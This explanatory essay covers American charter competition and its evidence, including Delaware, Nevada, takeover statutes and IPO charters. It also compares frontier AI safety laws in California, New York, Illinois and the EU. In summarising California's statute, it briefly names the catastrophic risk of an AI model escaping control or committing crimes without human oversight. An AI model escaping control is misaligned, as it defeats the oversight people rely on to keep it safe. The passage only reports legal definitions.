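# Corporate charter competition and what its evidence says about competing AI safety rules

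## How a company picks its corporate law, and how AI rules reach it

Charter competition is the rivalry among American states to have companies incorporate under their corporate law. Founders create a company by filing a charter, a short founding document, with a state government. They may file it in a state where the company has no office, workers or customers. Corporate law differs from state to state, and states earn fees from the companies they charter. Scholars have argued for about fifty years over whether this freedom of choice has made the law better or worse for shareholders.

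The law professor Marcel Kahan (2023), in *The State of State Competition for Incorporations Revisited*, observes that scholars in other fields treat charter competition as the model case of regulatory competition, in which governments shape rules to attract or keep firms, people or activity. But corporate law scholars still disagree about where the competition leads, and even about whether states compete much at all. Writers on AI policy now draw on the same case. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed safety rules for AI developers, and a natural worry is that governments will undercut one another with weaker rules. Whether the history of charters supports that worry depends a good deal on how companies come under the law in each field.

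### What a charter decides

Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state that charters a company governs relations among its managers, directors and shareholders, wherever the company operates. That law determines how shareholders elect directors, when they can sue them, and how far a board may go to fend off a takeover bid. Most other law applies regardless of where a company is chartered. For example, if a chemical company has a Delaware charter and a single plant in Ohio, its shareholders sue its directors under Delaware law, but Ohio and federal rules determine what the plant may release into the river and what it must pay its workers. If the company moved its charter to Nevada, Nevada law would govern its shareholders' rights, but the plant would still need the same permits.

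Many European states long followed a different rule, known as the "real seat" rule, which required a company to incorporate where it kept its main office. In a series of cases between 1999 and 2003, the European Court of Justice required member states to recognise companies chartered elsewhere in the Union.

American founders choose a company's state of incorporation, and so its corporate law, when they set it up. Its few owners can easily change that choice before the company first sells shares to the public. After that, changing states requires a formal reincorporation, though the company's staff, factories and headquarters stay where they are. In the usual method, as Kahan describes it, the company creates a wholly owned subsidiary in the new state and merges into it. The subsidiary survives and carries on the business under the new state's law. The board of directors must recommend the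 merger, and holders of at least a majority of the shares entitled to vote must approve it.

Either the board or the shareholders can therefore stop a move. The board can decline to recommend a move that shareholders want, and shareholders can vote down one that suits only the managers. Public companies move steadily but not in great numbers. Guhan Subramanian, whose figures Kahan cites, counted 373 moves from 1991 to 2001, and Eldar and Magnolfi found 607 from 1995 to 2013. Both counts average a little over thirty a year.

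### From New Jersey to Delaware

New Jersey took the early lead in the 1890s by offering companies a permissive corporate statute, cheap registration and a lower franchise tax than other states charged. The franchise tax is the yearly fee a company pays to its state of incorporation, and it gives a state a reason to charter companies that do all their business elsewhere. Delaware copied the New Jersey statute at the end of the decade. In 1913 Woodrow Wilson, as governor of New Jersey, got seven statutes passed that tightened the state's law. Companies then turned to Delaware, which has led ever since and gets a substantial part of its revenue from the companies it charters.

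Very little had kept those companies in New Jersey. Delaware's position is more secure, which Kahan and Michael Klausner attribute partly to network benefits, meaning that a body of law is more valuable when many other companies use it. Lawyers and investors already know Delaware law and expect to go on using it, and each new judgment makes the outcomes of later disputes easier to predict. Even so, several well-known companies, including Tesla, have left since 2024.

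### Bottom and top

The fiercest dispute is over whether this competition makes the law better or worse. The race to the bottom is the claim that competition moves law toward harming the people it should protect, and the race to the top is the claim that it moves law toward benefiting them. In corporate law, those people are shareholders alone. Kahan describes the bottom as law that favours managers at shareholders' expense, and the top as law that maximises the value of the firm. A statute that let managers keep their jobs by blocking every takeover bid while the share price fell would be a move toward the bottom. A statute that raised the share price would be a move toward the top, even if it did so at the expense of the company's workers.

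Scholars chose this narrow yardstick deliberately. Kahan places the law's concern for creditors and employees in a separate debate about whether Congress should write a federal corporate law. A scholar can therefore believe firmly in the race to the top without holding a view on whether it benefits the wider public.

### Two measuring tools

Researchers who want to know whether a state's law helps shareholders rely mainly on two tools. The figures that follow are invented.

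An event study measures how far share prices moved from their expected path when news arrived. Suppose a company announces on a Monday that it will reincorporate in Delaware. Over the past year its shares have typically risen 1.2% on days when the whole market rose 1%. The market rises 1% that Monday, so the expected return is 1.2%. The shares in fact rise 2%. The difference is the abnormal return, the part that market movements do not explain:

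abnormal return = actual return − expected return = 2.0% − 1.2% = 0.8%

For a company worth $5 billion, an abnormal return of 0.8% is a gain of $40 million. But one company's return on one day is weak evidence, because its shares may stray from their expected path by 2% on any ordinary day. If a researcher averages 100 companies that made the same announcement on different dates, the ordinary noise shrinks to about 0.2% (2% divided by the square root of 100), and an average abnormal return of 0.8% is hard to attribute to chance. Share prices respond to everything investors learn that day, so if a company announces its move together with a planned acquisition, the effects of the two are hard to separate. The method also misses any price change that happened earlier because investors guessed the news weeks in advance.

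Studies that use Tobin's q compare levels of company value instead of changes in it. Tobin's q is a company's market value divided by the replacement cost of its assets, which researchers usually approximate by book value, the figure in the company's accounts. If investors value a company at $1.5 billion and its books show assets of $1 billion, its q is 1.5. If Delaware companies averaged 1.5 and companies elsewhere averaged 1.4, investors would be paying about 7% more for each dollar of assets in a Delaware company. Delaware law may have caused that gap, but it could also arise because promising young companies tend to choose Delaware. Researchers adjust for size, industry and growth, but they can't adjust for differences they don't observe.

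Both tools measure value to investors, so neither reflects a loss to people who own no shares unless it ends up costing the company money.

### Whom the AI laws bind

AI safety legislation of the last two years has focused on "frontier" developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Legislators identify them by the amount of computing used in training. California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, with effect from January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The statute, listed in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more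 than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and leave safety staff free to report dangers. A large developer must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. The law sets no limit on the risk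 itself. Each developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer departs from them.

New York followed California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and then, on March 27, 2026, an overhauled version that tracks California's law in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's law. It also requires a large developer to register by filing a disclosure statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services, to name its principal owners in that statement, and to pay a share of the cost of administering the law. Registration had opened by mid-November 2026, and the attorney general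 had announced a dedicated enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, also requires a yearly independent audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies the audit as the notable difference from the other two laws. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer and must see unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the audit report. In all three states, a developer may instead report incidents under an equivalent federal standard once the state has designated one, but Illinois will accept only a standard that also requires independent audits.

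The EU AI Act is much broader than the state laws and also covers uses of AI in fields such as regulated products, but its rules for general-purpose models resemble theirs. As a rough guide, the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, images or video. Its provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10^25 operations, the law presumes "systemic risk", and the provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. This threshold is a tenth of the American one, so the European duties apply to models that none of the three state laws cover. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon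 cross the threshold, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's powers have included testing a model, fining its provider and having the model withdrawn from the market, according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (European Commission, 2026). Rules for high-risk systems take effect on December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

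| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^23 as a guide; over 10^25 for systemic-risk duties |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | 3% of global annual turnover |
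| Start of duties | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit January 1, 2028 | August 2, 2025; enforcement August 2, 2026 |
| Source | AGORA, DLA Piper | New York State Legislature | Illinois General Assembly | European Commission, European Commission |

### What brings a developer under each law

None of these laws bases coverage on where a developer is incorporated. New York's statute, the clearest example, applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party. A single customer in Albany would seem to be enough. Developers must give the address of their principal place of business when they register, but that address doesn't affect whether the law covers them. Illinois applies nearly the same test to its own disclosure filing, but the definitions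 behind its other duties mention no connection to Illinois.

California's definitions contain no territorial test, whether of sales, deployment or place of business. The law firm Baker Botts, in *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* (2025), expects California to apply the statute to companies that sell AI products there, as it applies other laws to businesses with sufficient contacts with the state. A court could interpret the statute's reach differently.

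*Article 2* of the EU AI Act binds anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. The European Commission counts offering a model through an online programming interface, a download or a cloud service as placing it on the market. The Act also covers foreign companies that offer no product in Europe, if people there use the output of their AI systems. Lawyers would call most of this a market-access rule, one that binds any firm that sells or deploys in a jurisdiction, even if it is based elsewhere.

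Suppose a large developer has a Nevada charter, keeps all its staff in Texas, and sells access to a frontier model to customers in Chicago, New York and Paris. It owes duties under Illinois, New York and EU law, and probably under California law too once it has customers there. Reincorporating in Delaware or Wyoming would not end any of those duties. Splitting the company up on paper would not bring it under the $500 million revenue threshold either, because Illinois, New York and California all count the revenue of affiliates under common control.

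A company chooses its corporate law by filing paperwork, while most AI rules apply based on the markets it serves or what it does. A company is incorporated in only one state at a time, but its AI duties accumulate because each of the three state legislatures made its requirements apply in addition to those of other laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have set a de facto national standard, since developers of advanced models will deploy them in those states and across the country.

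Where a company develops a model still matters if the model never reaches a customer. New York's law covers a model that a company develops in the state and sells nowhere. A developer could stay outside that law by doing the work in another state, but this may mean moving engineers and data centres. The EU Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. A developer that kept its strongest model in-house could therefore stay outside the European rules, provided it did not use the model for internal work essential to a service it sells to others.

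## The case that charter competition harms shareholders

### Cary's charge against Delaware

The modern debate began in 1974, when the law professor William Cary published *Federalism and Corporate Law*. Cary argued that states want the franchise taxes companies pay, which can be substantial for a small state, and that managers have the most say in where a company incorporates. He concluded that states will write law that suits managers, even where it harms shareholders. Cary thought Delaware was leading a race to the bottom and proposed that Congress adopt federal standards of corporate responsibility.

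Kahan recounts that Cary based his conclusion about the race on several recent Delaware Supreme Court decisions, which he found too favourable to managers. But this assumes a view of what the best law would be. A reader who thinks courts should usually defer to boards could read the same decisions and find little wrong.

Kahan also describes a later, more systematic test by Brian Cheffins, Steven Bank and Harwell Wells. They scored shareholders' rights from 1899 onward under Delaware law, Illinois law and the Model Business Corporation Act, a template statute that many states adopt. Two of their three indexes fell modestly, and the third was mixed. The trends were similar for all three bodies of law, even though Illinois and the model act's drafters competed little, if at all, for charters during much of the period. That counts against Cary, though a pessimist could answer that Illinois and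 the drafters were copying Delaware.

### Bebchuk's narrower claim

Investors in American companies have earned far too much for charter competition to be a literal race to the very bottom, which would end with managers owning everything. Ralph Winter replied to Cary in 1977 that markets punish managers who choose bad law. Lucian Bebchuk, now the scholar most closely identified with the pessimists, accepted part of this argument. In *Federalism and the Corporation* (1992), he set out limits to what competition can do well instead of condemning it outright. In Kahan's summary of the theory, companies will choose law that favours managers and lowers the company's value, but only if the loss isn't excessive compared with what managers gain.

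In a hypothetical example, a chief executive owns 2% of a company worth $1 billion and earns $2 million a year. A rule that blocks hostile takeovers would lower the company's value by 3%. The executive would lose $600,000 on the shares but might protect several years' pay, and so favours the rule. A rule that halved the company's value would cost the executive $10 million, which a $2 million salary would not make up for. The executive has nothing personal at stake in routine matters, such as how to give notice of a meeting, and wants a sensible rule as much as any shareholder does.

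Competition should therefore work fairly well on most of corporate law and badly where managers gain a lot and shareholders lose a moderate amount. Takeover defences are the leading example, because a hostile bidder, who buys a company's shares over the board's objection, usually replaces its managers. Another example is self-dealing, in which an insider does business with the company on terms that favour the insider. Bebchuk wanted federal rules, or at least federal minimum standards, for matters of this kind. As listed in *Market Segmentation* (Barzuza 2012), they also include mergers that force out minority shareholders, contested board elections and limits on dividends.

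Pessimists doubt that the shareholder vote on a reincorporation is much of a safeguard, for two reasons. Shareholders often can't tell how a move will affect the value of their shares. Managers also choose which moves to propose, and can pick the one that benefits themselves most among those that leave shareholders no worse off. Kahan calls this a "crawl upwards", because each move raises the company's value, if only by a little. Kahan finds the point about ignorance less persuasive than it once was, because large funds now hold big stakes, vote on the same questions at many companies and hire firms to advise them. But these funds still can't vote for a move they would like if the board never proposes it.

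Network benefits make the pessimists' theory harder to test. In a formal model by Oren Bar-Gill, Michal Barzuza and Bebchuk, states favor managers too much, yet shareholders still do better in the dominant state than in any other because of its network benefits and courts. A company could therefore gain value by moving to Delaware even if competition had made Delaware's law worse than it should be.

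### Old companies and new ones

Companies about to go public are a problem for this theory. If investors pay less for shares in a company with bad law, the founders lose money on the sale. They should therefore choose good law, and a state that wants their business should offer it.

Pessimists answer that states have more to gain from companies that are already public. Bebchuk and Cohen (2003), in *Firms' Decisions Where to Incorporate*, counted 6,530 public companies outside finance at the end of 1999. Their figures imply that about 2,000 companies went public from 1996 to 2000, or some 400 a year. Companies pay franchise taxes every year, so a state where many companies are already incorporated can lose far more by annoying their managers than it can gain from one year's newly public companies.

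Only thirty or so public companies a year change states, though, far fewer than go public. Kahan also argues that if Delaware wrote its law for the managers of established companies, founders ought to avoid it. But in Bebchuk and Cohen's data, Delaware had 58% of all public companies and 68% of those that had recently gone public. Kahan thinks it more plausible that Delaware takes a middle position between managers and shareholders and otherwise competes on quality, with good courts and up-to-date statutes, which would appeal to both founders and established companies.

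### Do antitakeover statutes attract companies?

If Bebchuk is right, states that shield managers from takeovers should do better in the market for charters. Many states have passed antitakeover statutes. One common kind stops a bidder who has bought a controlling stake from merging with the company for several years unless the company's board agreed before the purchase. Bebchuk and Ferrell's *Federalism and Takeover Law* argued that these statutes had little policy basis, and that states had given managers more freedom to resist bids than even the commentators most in favor of such resistance had recommended.

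Bebchuk and Cohen tested the prediction on their 6,530 companies. Most companies that don't incorporate in Delaware incorporate in the state where they have their headquarters, so the test compared the share of local companies each state kept. Illinois kept 11% and California 22%, while Indiana kept 70% and Minnesota 75%. After adjusting for other features of the companies and states, Bebchuk and Cohen estimated that a state with no antitakeover statutes would keep 23% of its local companies and a state with the full standard set would keep 49%. States with more statutes also attracted more companies from elsewhere.

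Guhan Subramanian reached a similar conclusion about standard statutes in *The Influence of Antitakeover Statutes on Incorporation Choice* (2002), but disagreed about the most severe ones. Massachusetts, for instance, made companies stagger their directors' terms, so a bidder would normally need two yearly elections to win a majority of the board. Pennsylvania and Ohio let companies claim the profits of certain failed bidders. Subramanian found that severe statutes made it harder for a state to keep its companies. Bebchuk and Cohen found neither a penalty nor a benefit, and suggested that these laws might be near the limit of what a state could do without deterring companies.

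These results show what companies choose, and they support the pessimists only if the statutes harm shareholders. A statute might instead help a board hold out for a better price. Bebchuk and Cohen argue that scholars can't believe both that antitakeover statutes generally serve shareholders badly and that competition gives states strong incentives to write the best law for shareholders.

The causation could also run the other way, from local charters to antitakeover statutes. Roberta Romano found that in many states local interest groups had lobbied for these statutes, sometimes when a bidder was threatening a local company. A state where many large companies already had their charters might well face more of this lobbying. It would then have both more statutes and more local charters, even if no company had stayed because of the statutes. Delaware also doesn't fit the pattern well. It leads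 the market by a wide margin, but Barzuza notes that it has adopted only one antitakeover statute, a relatively mild one.

In *Regulatory Competition and the Market for Corporate Law*, Eldar and Magnolfi modelled where companies chose to incorporate from 1995 to 2013, allowing for inertia, the tendency of companies to stay where they are. They concluded that most companies dislike antitakeover statutes and laws that protect officers from liability, which is the opposite of what the pessimists expect. The allowance for inertia may explain part of the disagreement. Bebchuk and Cohen used data from a single point in time, so a company that had not considered its charter for forty years counted as much as one that had moved the month before.

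Kahan's own study of companies going public found that antitakeover statutes made no significant difference to where companies incorporated, after controlling for the quality of a state's courts and the flexibility of its law. One good reason to expect this is that a board can usually adopt a "poison pill", which lets every shareholder except the bidder buy new shares at a discount once the bidder's stake passes a set level. This shrinks the bidder's stake and makes the takeover prohibitively expensive. Most antitakeover statutes add little to that protection, so it is unclear why managers would choose a state for them.

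The statute studies are therefore weak support for the pessimists, and the evidence as a whole doesn't establish what most companies want. But poison pills don't help the optimists' case, because state law permits them, and Bebchuk and Ferrell objected partly to the freedom that states give boards to use such defences. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, two of the best-known early optimists, agreed with Bebchuk that managers regularly choose rules that protect them from hostile bids and lower the company's value.

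### Nevada sells protection from lawsuits

Nevada fits Cary's description better than Delaware ever did. In 2001 its legislature considered a bill to protect directors and officers from most shareholder lawsuits. Senator Mark James, who chaired the judiciary committee, wanted to raise incorporation fees and argued that Nevada should offer protection in return, since directors "are the ones who decide where to incorporate". Michael Bonner, a local lawyer, told the committee that companies would pick Delaware if the two states' laws were equally good.

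Opponents expected the bill to attract disreputable companies. Senator Dina Titus said the state might as well put up a sign reading "Sleaze balls and rip off artists welcome here". Titus voted for the bill anyway, because the expected $30 million in revenue was to fund raises for teachers.

The new law changed the default. Since 1987 Nevada companies had been able to adopt broad protection if their shareholders approved. From 2001 they all had it automatically, including companies whose shareholders had never voted for it. Barzuza compared the result with Delaware law as it stood in 2012:

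| What a director or officer did | Delaware | Nevada |
|---|---|---|
| Acted carelessly | Officers liable; directors liable unless the charter waives it | Not liable by default |
| Put personal interests before the company's | Liable | Not liable by default |
| Acted in bad faith, for example by knowingly neglecting duties | Liable | Not liable by default |
| Took an improper personal benefit | Liable | Not liable by default |
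| Committed fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing breach of law | Liable | Liable |

Delaware has since allowed companies to give officers limited protection through their charters, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Nevadaware Divergence* (2024), but Nevada's protection remains broader and automatic. Nevada also relaxed its takeover law in 1999. Nevada courts generally defer to a board that resists a bid, and managers who are selling the company have no duty to accept the highest offer.

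Nevada then raised its maximum yearly fee from $85 to $11,100 in 2003. Its share of public companies incorporated outside their home state rose from 5.56% in 2000 to 7.01% in 2003, then fell to 6.66% by 2008, so Nevada kept most of this small gain despite the higher fee. Delaware's maximum was $180,000 at the time, so some companies surely came to save money. Barzuza doubts that this explains much, because most states charge almost nothing and a company that only wanted a low fee could have stayed in its home state.

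Nevada had attracted about 400 public companies by 2012, roughly a tenth of Delaware's number. If they all paid the maximum, the state would collect about $4.4 million a year. That is far less than $30 million, so most of Nevada's incorporation revenue must come from private businesses.

Barzuza calls the strategy market segmentation. Nevada serves the minority of companies that want what Delaware forbids. Delaware can't easily copy Nevada, because doing so might provoke Congress, damage Delaware's reputation and make its high fees hard to justify. Evidence suggests that Nevada's customers want protection. Contracts that oblige the company to cover directors' legal costs were more than four times as common in Nevada as in Delaware. Nevada also drew few companies from the five states with the strongest takeover protection, where managers had less reason to leave. Those states had about 16%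 of public company headquarters in Bebchuk and Cohen's data and supplied about 15% of Delaware's out-of-state companies, but only 5% of Nevada's.

Unlike Cary, Barzuza describes Delaware as moving toward the top and Nevada toward the bottom, with companies sorting themselves between them. The danger is that the companies that most need oversight will choose the state with the least. Barzuza also warned that Nevada might pull Delaware toward the bottom. *In Nevada, Controlling Shareholders Are Off the Hook* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) reports that Nevada extended its shield to controlling shareholders in May 2025, after Delaware's SB 21 had narrowed court review of self-dealing.

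### Do Nevada companies do worse?

Barzuza and David Smith studied accounting restatements, in which a company admits that its earlier financial reports were wrong. From 2000 to 2008, companies incorporated in Nevada restated almost twice as often as companies elsewhere. After adjustments for industry, size, age, growth and a Nevada headquarters, the gap was still as much as 40%. It was clearest for restatements that involved fraud or set off an official investigation. Federal law governs most financial reporting, so the finding is stronger evidence about which companies Nevada attracts than about how its law affects them.

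Investors did not seem to discount these companies much. Measured by Tobin's q, Nevada companies were worth about as much as similar companies in the average state, though less than those in Delaware. Barzuza suggests that a Nevada charter is a mixed signal because some companies go there for the lower fee and others for the protection. Tobin's q fell more at Nevada companies that restated their accounts than at restating companies elsewhere.

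Defenders of Nevada offer a more benign explanation, which is that lawsuits cost money and a small company with watchful owners may not need them. According to the law firm Allen Matkins, Bruce Kobayashi and Larry Ribstein accepted that the law may be lax but denied that it is "suboptimally lax". *Can Lax Corporate Law Increase Shareholder Value?* (Eldar 2018) found that Nevada law does not harm the companies that choose it and may raise their value, particularly that of small companies with large inside owners and few institutional shareholders. In Barzuza and Smith's data, Nevada's companies are indeed small, with median assets of about $18 million, compared with $311 million in Delaware.

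Nevada's secretary of state, Francisco Aguilar, argues that the shield is narrower than critics claim, since directors remain liable for most self-dealing because it is intentional. Barzuza replies in *Nevada v. Delaware* (2026) with a case in which two executives signed each other's pay contracts for ten years and raised their combined stake from 5% to 50% by awarding themselves stock. The court found that they had "milked" the company but dismissed the suit because the shareholders had not set out specific facts showing intentional wrongdoing. Such facts are hard for shareholders to get because Nevada does not let them see board minutes.

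The most direct evidence of harm comes from a 2017 Nevada law that made clear that directors need not put shareholders first and gave directors more protection from lawsuits. In *What are the Costs of Weakening Shareholder Primacy?*, Bennett, Stulz and Wang (2026) compared the same companies before and after the change, which largely avoids the problem that Nevada attracts unusual companies. Their summary for the Cato Institute reports that more relatives of executives joined boards, the proportion of independent directors fell and directors missed more meetings. Company values also fell. The companies made more acquisitions, and the summary adds that investors reacted worse to these acquisitions than to earlier ones.

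Eldar's result and this one can both be right. Eldar studied companies that had chosen Nevada, and their owners may have known they could do without strict law. The 2017 law also changed the terms for companies already incorporated there, whose shareholders had no vote on it.

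## The case that charter competition serves shareholders

### Winter's reply to Cary

Cary assumed that managers who choose a lax state get away with it. Ralph Winter, then a law professor and later a federal judge, argued in 1977 that they don't. Loewenstein (2000), in *Delaware as Demon*, sets out the argument, which runs in four steps:

1. Investors know which state's law governs a company. If that law lets managers take value from shareholders, investors pay less for the shares.
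2. A company with cheap shares has to give up more of itself for each dollar it raises, so its capital costs more than its competitors' capital does.
3. Capital is a cost of production like any other. The company's profits fall, and its share price falls with them.
4. The low price attracts a hostile bidder, who can buy control, move the company to a state with better law and profit from the recovery. The old managers lose their jobs.

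Managers who want to keep their jobs should therefore choose law that investors value, and states that want charters will have to supply it. Winter did not discuss the Delaware decisions that had alarmed Cary. Loewenstein suggests Winter might have answered that investors judge shareholders' interests better than law professors do.

Some direct evidence supports the second step. Between them, 23 states adopted "universal demand" laws at different times, making it harder for shareholders to sue managers on the company's behalf. In *Shareholder Protection and the Cost of Capital* (2018), Houston, Lin and Xie used the staggered dates to isolate the effect of these laws on the return that investors demand. A 2015 version of the paper reports that this return rose after shareholders' rights to sue weakened. Winter's theory predicts that rise, but it does not predict that 23 states would pass such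 laws.

### Easterbrook and Fischel, and the takeover problem

Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel developed Winter's point into a general theory in *The Economic Structure of Corporate Law* (1991). They treated a state's corporate code as a standard-form contract between investors and managers. Companies differ, so a good code consists mostly of default terms that a company can change, and investors judge the result when they decide what to pay for the shares. They also defended the focus on shareholders, who get whatever is left after a company pays its workers, lenders and suppliers what it owes them. Romano's *The Market for Corporate Law Redux* (2014) cites them for the view that running a company in shareholders' interests therefore maximises its value, which benefits everyone who deals with it.

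They had conceded earlier that managers regularly choose takeover defences that lower a company's value. Kahan (2014), in *The State of State Competition for Incorporations*, traces this concession to a 1981 article in the *Harvard Law Review*. It matters more than an ordinary exception would, because Winter's fourth step relies on hostile bidders to remove managers who choose bad law, and a rule that keeps bidders out also protects the managers who chose it. Romano adds that market pressure works best on managers who expect to stay. A takeover ends managers' relationship with the shareholders, so managers who face one have less reason to care what investors will think of them afterwards.

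Romano accepts that competition has worked badly for takeover statutes but argues that the damage is limited. Pennsylvania's 1990 law on failed bidders' profits lowered share prices, but it let companies opt out. Institutional investors pressed boards to opt out, and almost three-quarters of the state's exchange-traded companies did, according to figures from Romano that Kahan cites. Hardly any other state copied the law.

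Local lobbying may also explain these takeover statutes better than competition for charters does. Delaware was slow to act, and more than twenty states passed 1980s-style takeover laws before it did. Most companies with Delaware charters have no factories or voters there, so no single takeover target has much influence, and the lawyers who draft Delaware's statutes represent bidders as well as targets. Romano doubts that Congress would do better. Most of its takeover bills in the 1980s aimed to restrict bids, and their sponsors often came from a target company's home state.

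### Founders pay for bad law when they sell

The optimists' argument is stronger for companies about to go public. Such a company has few owners, who usually control its board and will get less for their shares if buyers discount them for bad law.

Investors would value a hypothetical company at $500 million under strict law. Under lax law, its founders could later make deals with the company that cost it $20 million and earn them $15 million, wasting the other $5 million. The founders plan to sell 40% of the shares and keep running the business. If they choose lax law before the sale, investors will expect the deals and value the company at $480 million, so the 40% will bring in $192 million instead of $200 million. If the founders can switch to lax law after the sale and the buyers didn't expect it, the buyers bear that $8 million loss.

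| | Lax law chosen before the sale | Lax law chosen after the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' loss on the 40% they sell | $8 million | None |
| Founders' loss on the 60% they keep | $12 million | $12 million |
| Founders' gain from the deals | $15 million | $15 million |
| Net result for founders | $5 million loss | $3 million gain |

The same people with the same shares therefore prefer strict law before the sale and lax law after it. Early investors who plan to sell all their shares have even more reason to want strict law, because they would bear part of the discount and gain nothing from the deals.

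The argument depends on investors pricing the law correctly. Kahan finds no convincing reason why investors would consistently overvalue companies with bad law, though pessimists have suggested that investors may misprice it. A state's corporate code is public and applies to every company chartered there, so it should be easier to price than terms that only one company uses. Small errors may persist, but a rule with a large effect on a company's value should affect its share price.

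But correct pricing doesn't guarantee strict law. *Bucking the Trend*, a study of companies that go public with controversial governance, notes that insiders still gain overall if their private benefits exceed the fall in the company's valuation. If the deals in the example brought the founders $25 million, they would choose lax law even before the sale and gain $5 million. Investors would not have overpaid, but the shares would be worth less than under strict law.

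Recent evidence on where companies incorporate fits the pricing argument fairly well. *Explaining Delaware's Dominance* (Eldar and Magnolfi, 2025) finds that companies with more institutional ownership are much more likely to choose Delaware when they go public, and attributes this to large investors' demand for protection. In the paper's model, institutional ownership and acquisitions explain Delaware's rise in market share from 1980 to 2010. Large investors may also prefer Delaware simply because they already know its law.

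### What founders put in their charters

The terms of a company's charter are a closer test, because founders choose them much as they choose a state of incorporation. If takeover defences lower a company's value and founders bear the loss, we would expect new companies to go public without such defences.

Daines and Klausner (2001), in *Do IPO Charters Maximize Firm Value?*, examined the charters of companies at their initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of shares to the public. About 43% of the companies had staggered boards, the defence that Massachusetts made compulsory. About 6% had dual-class stock, which gives insiders' shares more votes than the public's and can let insiders block a takeover. Venture capital and buyout funds are experienced sellers and should be especially careful about the price. The companies they backed used dual-class stock less often than others did,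 but had staggered boards just as often.

This is a problem for optimists who think staggered boards lower value. On their theory, founders should avoid staggered boards and even write charters that limit a board's power to adopt other defences, but the founders in the sample did not. Optimists could reply that the defences are good for shareholders, perhaps because they help a board bargain for a higher price or let managers plan for the long term. Daines and Klausner tested both explanations and found that neither fit the pattern. Companies used defences where takeovers were most likely and where outsiders could most easily judge managers' performance, which looks more like managers protecting themselves.

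But the figures are hard for pessimists to explain too. If managers got what they wanted, most charters would have had staggered boards, and far more than 6% would have had dual-class stock, which protects managers better. The low figure suggests that investors pay less for shares in companies with the strongest defences, and that most founders won't accept the lower price. Kahan suggests that staggered boards may have had little effect on the offering price because it was unclear whether they helped or harmed a company. The pricing argument would then work for terms that are plainly bad but give little guidance on the doubtful ones.

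Practice has since moved in the pessimists' direction. *Corporate Legacy* (Schwartz 2015) found that essentially all modern companies go public with takeover defences, and that the vast majority adopt an effective staggered board, which a bidder can't easily get around. The objection that the milder defences are rare therefore no longer counts for much against the pessimists.

Other researchers think the defences may be worth having, at least for a time. A study summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Does Private Firm Innovation Affect Anti-Takeover Provisions in Corporate Charters?* (2018) found that companies with stronger defences produced more and better patents in the years after going public. Those that had also been highly innovative before going public sold their shares at higher valuations than other companies. Johnson, Karpoff and Yi find that the effect of defences on value changes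 from positive to negative as companies age, and that companies remove them only when they have become very costly and removing them costs little. Founders could be right to adopt a staggered board, and investors right to pay for it, even if it later does harm. This would explain much of the mixed evidence, but older companies would still have defences that their shareholders would be better off without.

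### Delaware's budget as a hostage

Winter's theory explains why managers would want good law today, and Roberta Romano asks why they would trust a state to keep it good. A company relies on the state to update the law as business changes, but the state could collect the franchise tax and neglect the law, or repeal the provisions that had attracted the company. The company would have little recourse, because the same state would be responsible for enforcing the bargain it had broken.

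In Romano's account, Delaware solves this problem by depending heavily on charter revenue. Franchise taxes averaged 17% of its tax revenue from 1966 to 2000, and were 20% or more each year from 1992. On a recent Cato Institute podcast, Peter Van Doren put the current share of revenue from incorporation fees at about a third. Delaware is too small to replace that money easily, so companies can expect it to maintain its corporate law. A large state can't give them the same assurance, because even a big income from charters would be a small part of its budget.

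Delaware has also invested in things with little other use, such as judges who specialise in corporate disputes and a long record of their decisions. Its constitution requires a two-thirds vote in both houses of the legislature to change the corporation code, which makes a sudden reversal like New Jersey's in 1913 much harder.

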